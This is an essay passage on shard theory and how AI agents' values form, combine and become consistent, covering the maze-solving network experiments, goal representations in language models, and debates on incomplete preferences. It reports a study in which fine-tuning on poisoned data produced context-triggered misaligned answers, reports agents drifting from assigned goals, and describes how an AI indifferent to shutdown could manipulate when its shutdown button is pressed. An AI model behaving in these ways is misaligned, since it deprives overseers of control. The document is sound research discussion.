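*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes. The network was rewarded only when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which during training always lay somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. The researchers therefore knew what the network had been rewarded for, which is an advantage over any study of people. They placed the cheese anywhere in the maze and recorded where the mouse went.

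The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region where it appeared in training and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4% using the straight-line distances from the corner to the cheese and from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. This removed more than a third of the errors, which is good evidence that the choice depends on the maze, but the remaining errors show that these three distances leave much of the choice unexplained.

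The mouse was more likely to go for cheese near the corner, where it had always found cheese in training. An earlier post by the same team, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), describes two mazes. In one, the mouse made a four-square detour to reach cheese near the corner, but in the other it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. Shard theory predicts this kind of difference because the first maze is more like those where the mouse earned its rewards.

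Turner had also predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent concerned only with how soon it gets the cheese should count steps, but a shard might respond to cheese that merely looks close. The data suggested such an effect, but the two distances are strongly correlated, and when the team checked for this problem, it judged the evidence for a separate straight-line effect to be weak.

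The cheese could be on any free square in the corner region, so reaching the region was never enough to earn the reward. The network learned to head there anyway. This fits Pope and Turner's claim that a creature that learns from reward need not end up wanting reward.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. They found by eye 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced their values with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel often drew the mouse towards the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the 11 channels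 can't be the only part of the network involved in seeking cheese.

In another test, the researchers measured how the network's internal activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that change made the mouse much less likely to seek the cheese. A similar adjustment for the corner made it more likely to go there. Making both adjustments at once produced both effects without interference, which surprised the researchers. This is the study's best evidence that the two influences are at least partly separate, but it doesn't show that there are exactly two. In some mazes the mouse went to neither place, and *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

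One reader asked why the channels should count as a motive, when they might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that any motive must eventually reduce to operations that are not themselves motives. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a spot that normally contains the cheese. This definition is reasonable, but it fits shards and subagents equally well. If the channels record the cheese's position for the rest of the network to use, they look more like an entry in a shared map than a subagent with its own map. The network was also an unlikely place to find full subagents, because it has no memory from one move to the next and so no part of it could follow a plan in secret.

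Sotala's model fits the results about as well as shard theory does, since two habits with varying strengths could produce them. The simplest committee fits badly. If one member wanted the cheese and one the corner, each step from the fork towards one target would lead away from the other, so one member would veto it and the mouse would stay at the fork. In the experiment, the mouse could stand still but usually went on to the cheese. Writing the maze into each member's scores would make the committee fit the results, but with the same drawback as before.

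### Goals inside language models

Language models are much larger, and they learn mostly by predicting text before any training with rewards. A contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* nevertheless thought shard theory was a fairly good description of how current models make decisions. Some recent experiments support the theory's claims about context.

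In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. When the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were insecure computer code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when it was instructed to answer in a format that resembled code.

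The bad behaviour was like a shard in that it appeared mainly in contexts similar to those in which the model had learned it. But the model had learned by imitating examples, without rewards, so the experiment doesn't test shard theory's account of where values come from. The behaviour also spread beyond the topics in its training, since training on poisoned recipes led to bad answers about money and boredom. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". A persona that affects so many topics seems to resemble a subagent more than a reflex does, but the researchers studied only the models' answers, which can't show whether any part of a model has its own world model.

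Context can also weaken a goal assigned to a model. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents were told first to minimise emissions and then to maximise profit. Most of the tested models drifted from their assigned goal, often both before and after the switch. In a 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped drifting within ten steps of the switch. A habit formed during the first phase could explain this, but so could a single system that misread its instructions in light of its earlier actions.

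Looking inside a model can help separate such explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined an agent moving through grid worlds and found internal maps of where the agent and its goal were. Before the agent reasoned about its next move, its internal state contained information about longer plans. Afterwards, the information was more narrowly about the next action. Unlike in the maze network, replacing parts of the internal state didn't reliably change what the agent did, so the maps may be real without controlling its behavior.

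In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues had more success changing behaviour. They gave a coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contained a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier text) whose output indicated the next task before the model began it. When they copied that output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same task up to 96% of the time, using different code.

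The model's internal signal for a task also persisted while it wrote the code, although a model of this kind can't carry an internal state forward through a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code written so far, and recomputes what remains to be done. In support of this, when they changed what the heads read from the instructions halfway through a task, the model switched to a different task. A goal can therefore guide a long series of actions without any part of the system holding it throughout, which one might expect a subagent to do. But these goals came from written instructions. A value learned from reward has no instruction for the model to reread, so it might persist differently.

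## Does a mind of many parts become one consistent agent?

When the shopper avoids the sweets aisle, her sweets shard stays inactive, so it earns no reward and grows no stronger, while the success of the plan strengthens her health shard. In Chan's summary, this is how "agentic" shards, those that pursue a specific goal strategically in every context, eventually take control. A shard for getting work done, for instance, keeps a person away from video games. In an artificial network, training methods that favour simplicity may speed up this process by removing superfluous circuits.

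Chan's toy model gives each shard a score and uses a rule called softmax to turn the scores into chances of deciding what the agent does. With two shards, whose scores are *a* and *b*, the first decides with probability

*P* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

If both scores are 0, each shard decides half the time. If the planning shard's score rises to 1 while its rival's stays at 0, the planning shard decides 73% of the time. At 3, it decides about 95% of the time, so the rival loses nearly all its influence even though its own score hasn't fallen.

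In the toy model, both shards compete over every decision, whereas real shards are active only in some contexts. A man who has avoided bars for a year has not reinforced his drinking shard, but he may not have weakened it either. If a friend brings him to a bar, that shard could be as strong as ever. The planning shard would then control which situations he encounters but have much less control over what he does in them.

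Chan himself is unsure about the takeover. He expects an agent's shards collectively to become more agentic as the agent becomes more coherent, but he thinks they might merge and reconcile instead of some taking control from others. The shopper would never buy chocolate after a takeover, but she might buy some on Sundays after a merger. One reader expected the most agentic part to take over and asked why any other shards should survive. Another answered that the planning system is made of shards, so better planning would not make them disappear.

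### The gap between reflexes and negotiators

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, complained that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated a common assumption about neural networks, that they are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. A more useful version, in his view, would explain how heuristics combine into simple subagents, and how those combine into larger, more goal-directed ones. He traced this idea to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. For example, ordinary moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, might combine into a utilitarian subagent that judges everything by its consequences. Pope and Turner had stressed how little most shards optimise, comparing them to a bacterium or a thermostat. Ngo thought they were so determined to rebut the idea of a rational utility maximiser that they had ignored how rational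 agents could emerge from shards.

Another critic liked the theory better but found a step missing. The theory begins with reflexes such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other. It was already unclear how a bundle of heuristics becomes a capable agent, and the critic thought shard theory left the same question unanswered for each shard within the mind.

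Turner replied that he had written about this middle stage once, in the account of the baby and the juice. A baby that turns towards the juice, then back to a friendly adult, then to the juice again gets neither, so learning should discourage this and favour a single plan that takes account of several shards. He agreed that a substantial gap remained. He had started writing pseudocode for how shards might plan and reflect, but burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had also come to think that theory mattered less until someone had confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards. He later took the maze-solving network as that confirmation.

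There is real pressure against dithering, but it works over seconds. A baby can avoid dithering simply by finishing its juice before it turns to the adult. A man who drinks on Friday and quits drinking on Saturday doesn't dither on either day, so the same pressure would do little to reconcile his two plans.

### Parts that bargain

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo's own proposal starts from parts that can already bargain. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and know something about their situation. One pressure pushes the agent towards fewer and simpler goals, while another pushes it to keep the goals it already has. The example of a medieval believer whose chief goal is to get his soul into heaven shows why neither pressure can completely override the other. If he learns that souls and heaven don't exist, he can keep the goal unchanged only by reasoning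 about an imaginary world in which they do. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while he is alive.

Bargaining also makes the result depend on history. A fairly stupid subagent that gains influence early enough can keep it after others have become much cleverer. Ngo compares this with the effect his childhood goals still have on him. He admits that the assumption that subagents are self-aware is less plausible for the lower-level parts of a mind, and a juice reflex is a very low-level part.

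By 2025 Ngo had turned to the form such a coalition might take. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, utility maximisers that merge into one must maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo imagines Alice and Bob, who each value every extra slice of cake equally. The merged agent would give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how they share it. He thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure in which neither can gain by cheating, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. The parts of a mind might similarly vote on goals and bid for the right to carry out a plan.

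One reader objected that Alice and Bob should want a deal that cannot be improved for both of them, and that these are the deals a weighted average produces, with a coin toss where necessary. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. Two spouses who each make some of the decisions will occasionally work against each other. They could prevent this by putting one of them in charge, but the other would have to trust that spouse to keep considering both their interests, so most couples accept the occasional conflict.

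Shards may need such protection less than spouses do. If they all share one world model, none has private beliefs with which to deceive the others. But nothing outside the mind enforces a bargain between its parts. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what would hold a later self to an agreement made by an earlier and more ignorant one. He tentatively answers that a self that breaks its predecessor's promises has little reason to expect its successors to keep its own. However, this argument seems to persuade few dieters when they are tempted to break their diets.

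### The gains a committee misses

Wentworth's 2019 committee can't lose money through a cycle of trades, but it can pass up a certain gain. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, raised this problem in a debate with Wentworth that Soares later wrote up. Suppose a committee with two members, Alice and Bob, receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. If they had accepted both, Bob would have broken even and Alice would have gained two peppers, one of which she could have given to Bob. Soares argued that competent traders would find some way to collect those peppers. Wentworth said this changed his view somewhat.

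In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the same opportunity pushes committees towards complete preferences. Wentworth gives a shorter version of the argument in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, and the pizza committee can illustrate it. Both members now value extra cheese at 0.2. With the pepperoni member's score first, pepperoni is still worth (1,0) and mushroom (0,1), and pepperoni with extra cheese is worth (1.2,0.2). The committee starts with pepperoni with probability 1/3 and mushroom with probability 2/3. It then receives one offer, which depends on the pizza it has.

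| Starting pizza | Chance | Offer | Effect on the two scores | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 1/3 | Mushroom | −1, +1 | Pepperoni member blocks | Accept |
| Mushroom | 2/3 | Pepperoni with extra cheese | +1.2, −0.8 | Mushroom member blocks | Accept half the time |

Without a contract, the members' average scores are 0.33 and 0.67. Under the contract, the committee still ends up with mushroom two times in three, but any pepperoni pizza now comes with extra cheese. The averages rise to 0.40 and 0.73, so both members should sign before they know which pizza they will start with. The contract has to be random because always accepting the second offer would cut the mushroom member's average to 0.47, and that member would refuse to sign.

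A committee that follows this contract acts like a single agent that scores pepperoni at 1 and both other pizzas at 1.5. Such an agent would always swap pepperoni for mushroom and wouldn't mind tossing a coin over the second offer. These scores count each of the mushroom member's points one and a half times. The members at first had no way to compare one's gain with the other's loss, but by making the contract they in effect agreed on an exchange rate. Wentworth concludes that incomplete preferences tend to become complete.

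He sees this as a problem for AI safety. One way to make an AI leave its shutdown button alone would be to give it no preference between outcomes in which someone presses the button and outcomes in which nobody does. But the AI might then cause the button to be pressed in some cases where nobody would have pressed it, and prevent an equal number of presses in other cases, to improve the outcomes without a press. The overall chance of a press would stay the same, but people would no longer control the button.

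### Planning without a single ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the committee misses these gains only because each member vetoes offers one at a time, ignoring what the committee might do in other circumstances. A committee that compared whole plans would reject refusing everything, because the contract is better for both members, but it still could not rank several of the remaining plans. For instance, accepting both offers every time gives averages of 0.80 and 0.47, while ending up with mushroom every time gives 0 and 1. The committee could pick any of these plans without passing up a guaranteed gain, so it doesn't need to settle on an exchange rate beforehand.

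Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes this reply in a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets the agent choose any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless another of those plans was strictly better at an earlier point. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and can't rank either against B. It starts with A and may swap it for B, then swap B for A−. If it judges each swap separately, it has no reason to refuse either, so it could end up with A− when it could have kept A. Petersen's rule allows it to end up with A or B, but never A−. He proves that agents that follow the rule are invulnerable even under uncertainty, although their preferences remain incomplete.

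Wentworth objected, in a comment on Petersen's essay, that this still leaves a problem once the agent picks one of its acceptable plans, because from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the plan involves someone pressing the shutdown button, the agent will make sure the button is pressed, which is what the designers wanted to avoid. Petersen's example of a mule suggests an answer. The mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and sets off towards the hay. An observer can now predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay to water.

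Petersen and Wentworth are both right, because they are describing different things. The mule's walk reveals no ranking of hay and water, and the mule might go the other way tomorrow, as Petersen says. But anyone who wants to change its course today will find it as hard to redirect as an animal that does prefer hay, which is Wentworth's point. Thornley partly concedes this in his comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, accepting that agents that stick to their plans act as if they had completed their preferences when someone tries to exploit them. He adds that this process can fill a gap in an agent's preferences but can't overturn a preference the agent already has. He therefore proposes giving an AI a strict preference for not resisting shutdown, which the process would not change.

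Surprises are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent gives up A for B, thinking the trade is final, and then discovers that it could swap B for A−. Petersen's extended rule makes it refuse, because it could have had A. The agent's choice therefore depends on its history where its preferences left the matter open, which is a form of path dependence much like Wentworth's hidden state. But Petersen also proves that surprises can't fill every gap in the agent's preferences. If the agent can rank any two options within a group but no two from different groups, then at least one option from each group always stays unranked against the others. An agent with only two groups could therefore end up with very few gaps, but never none. The proof doesn't cover chance events, which Petersen left for later work.

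### Could shards make such a contract?

Contracts also take effort to work out and enforce. In the pizza example, each member gains less than 0.07 on average. To get that gain, the committee has to estimate the chance of each starting pizza, foresee both offers, toss a fair coin and hold the members to the result. When the committee turns out to have pepperoni, the pepperoni member must give up a full point and would much rather break the contract. If the effort outweighs the gain, the committee does better with its simple vetoes.

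Most shards could not begin to trade with one another, because by default they do not plan. Wentworth made a similar point to Soares when he said that no argument would persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to make side trades in the molecule that cells use for energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems miss certain gains, and thought this showed why nobody worries about a pancreas taking over the world.

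Reinforcement might have the same effect as a contract between shards, without any negotiation. If giving way to one shard in the morning and another in the afternoon reliably brings more reward than holding out for both, credit assignment can strengthen the habit of alternating. This should work best when a concession and its benefit are close together in time. If credit assignment reaches back only about thirty seconds, as Udell suggests, it would seldom link a sacrifice on Monday to a benefit on Thursday.

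A person can also make the contract on behalf of their shards. The man who drinks on Fridays might decide on Sunday evening to allow himself two beers a week. But he decides this at home, where his drinking shard is quiet and his wish to be sober is strong. On Wentworth's model, each member agrees only if it expects to gain. Here one side sets the terms while the other is dormant, which looks more like Chan's power grab than his merger. This may be why such resolutions so often fail at the bar. If the man vividly imagined the bar before deciding, he could activate the drinking shard and give it some influence on the terms. He might then settle on a larger allowance and be more likely to keep to it.

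### Choosing to become consistent

Some minds can plan well enough to redesign their own values. Turner thinks many shard-based minds would eventually become something like a utility maximiser. He has sketched how this could happen in an AI trained to value diamonds, whose shards begin to negotiate with one another as they grow more sophisticated. DragonGod argues that a mind with contextual values would not choose to replace them with a fixed utility function.

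DragonGod's argument is persuasive where a person values the difference between contexts. A judge who is strict in court and indulgent with her grandchildren would gain nothing by her own standards from adopting one level of leniency for both. A utility function could score court and home separately, but then adopting it would change nothing about her. Turner's expectation is more plausible where the context is merely a trigger. The man at the bar may not think that beer is more worth having in a bar. On Saturday morning he would probably remove the trigger if he could, and he would become more consistent without giving up anything he cared about on reflection. On Friday night he might decide differently, so how a mind changes could depend on which shards are active when it gets the chance to change itself.

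Pressure could also come from other agents. One of Ngo's readers argued that utility maximisers can merge easily, so other agents, including humans, may feel they have to become utility maximisers to join a winning coalition, perhaps before they understand what they want. Ngo thought simple, readable goals mattered more for merging than having a utility function. Companies merge fairly easily because they can all claim to maximise value for shareholders, and royal marriages could unite Spain because the interests of two monarchs were much simpler than those of two countries.

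AI systems are easier to test on this point than people. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. An agent that lacks a preference might be indifferent, but a tester can check by slightly improving one option, as with the dollar offered to the pizza committee. If the agent still sometimes chooses each, its preferences have a gap.

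Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to remove such gaps in an agent's preferences. When an agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one of the best strategies is to make the same choice every time it returns to a state, and an agent that learns this strategy has complete preferences by Thornley's definition. He and his colleagues trained some simple agents differently, to keep them from caring how long they ran before shutdown. The agents earned less reward if they repeatedly chose runs of the same length, and they could not observe or remember their earlier choices, so they could vary the length only by choosing at random. This worked well, so training can also create gaps. But these agents were much too simple to notice that a contract might benefit them, and a more capable agent might keep the gaps only if it also learned to choose between whole plans.
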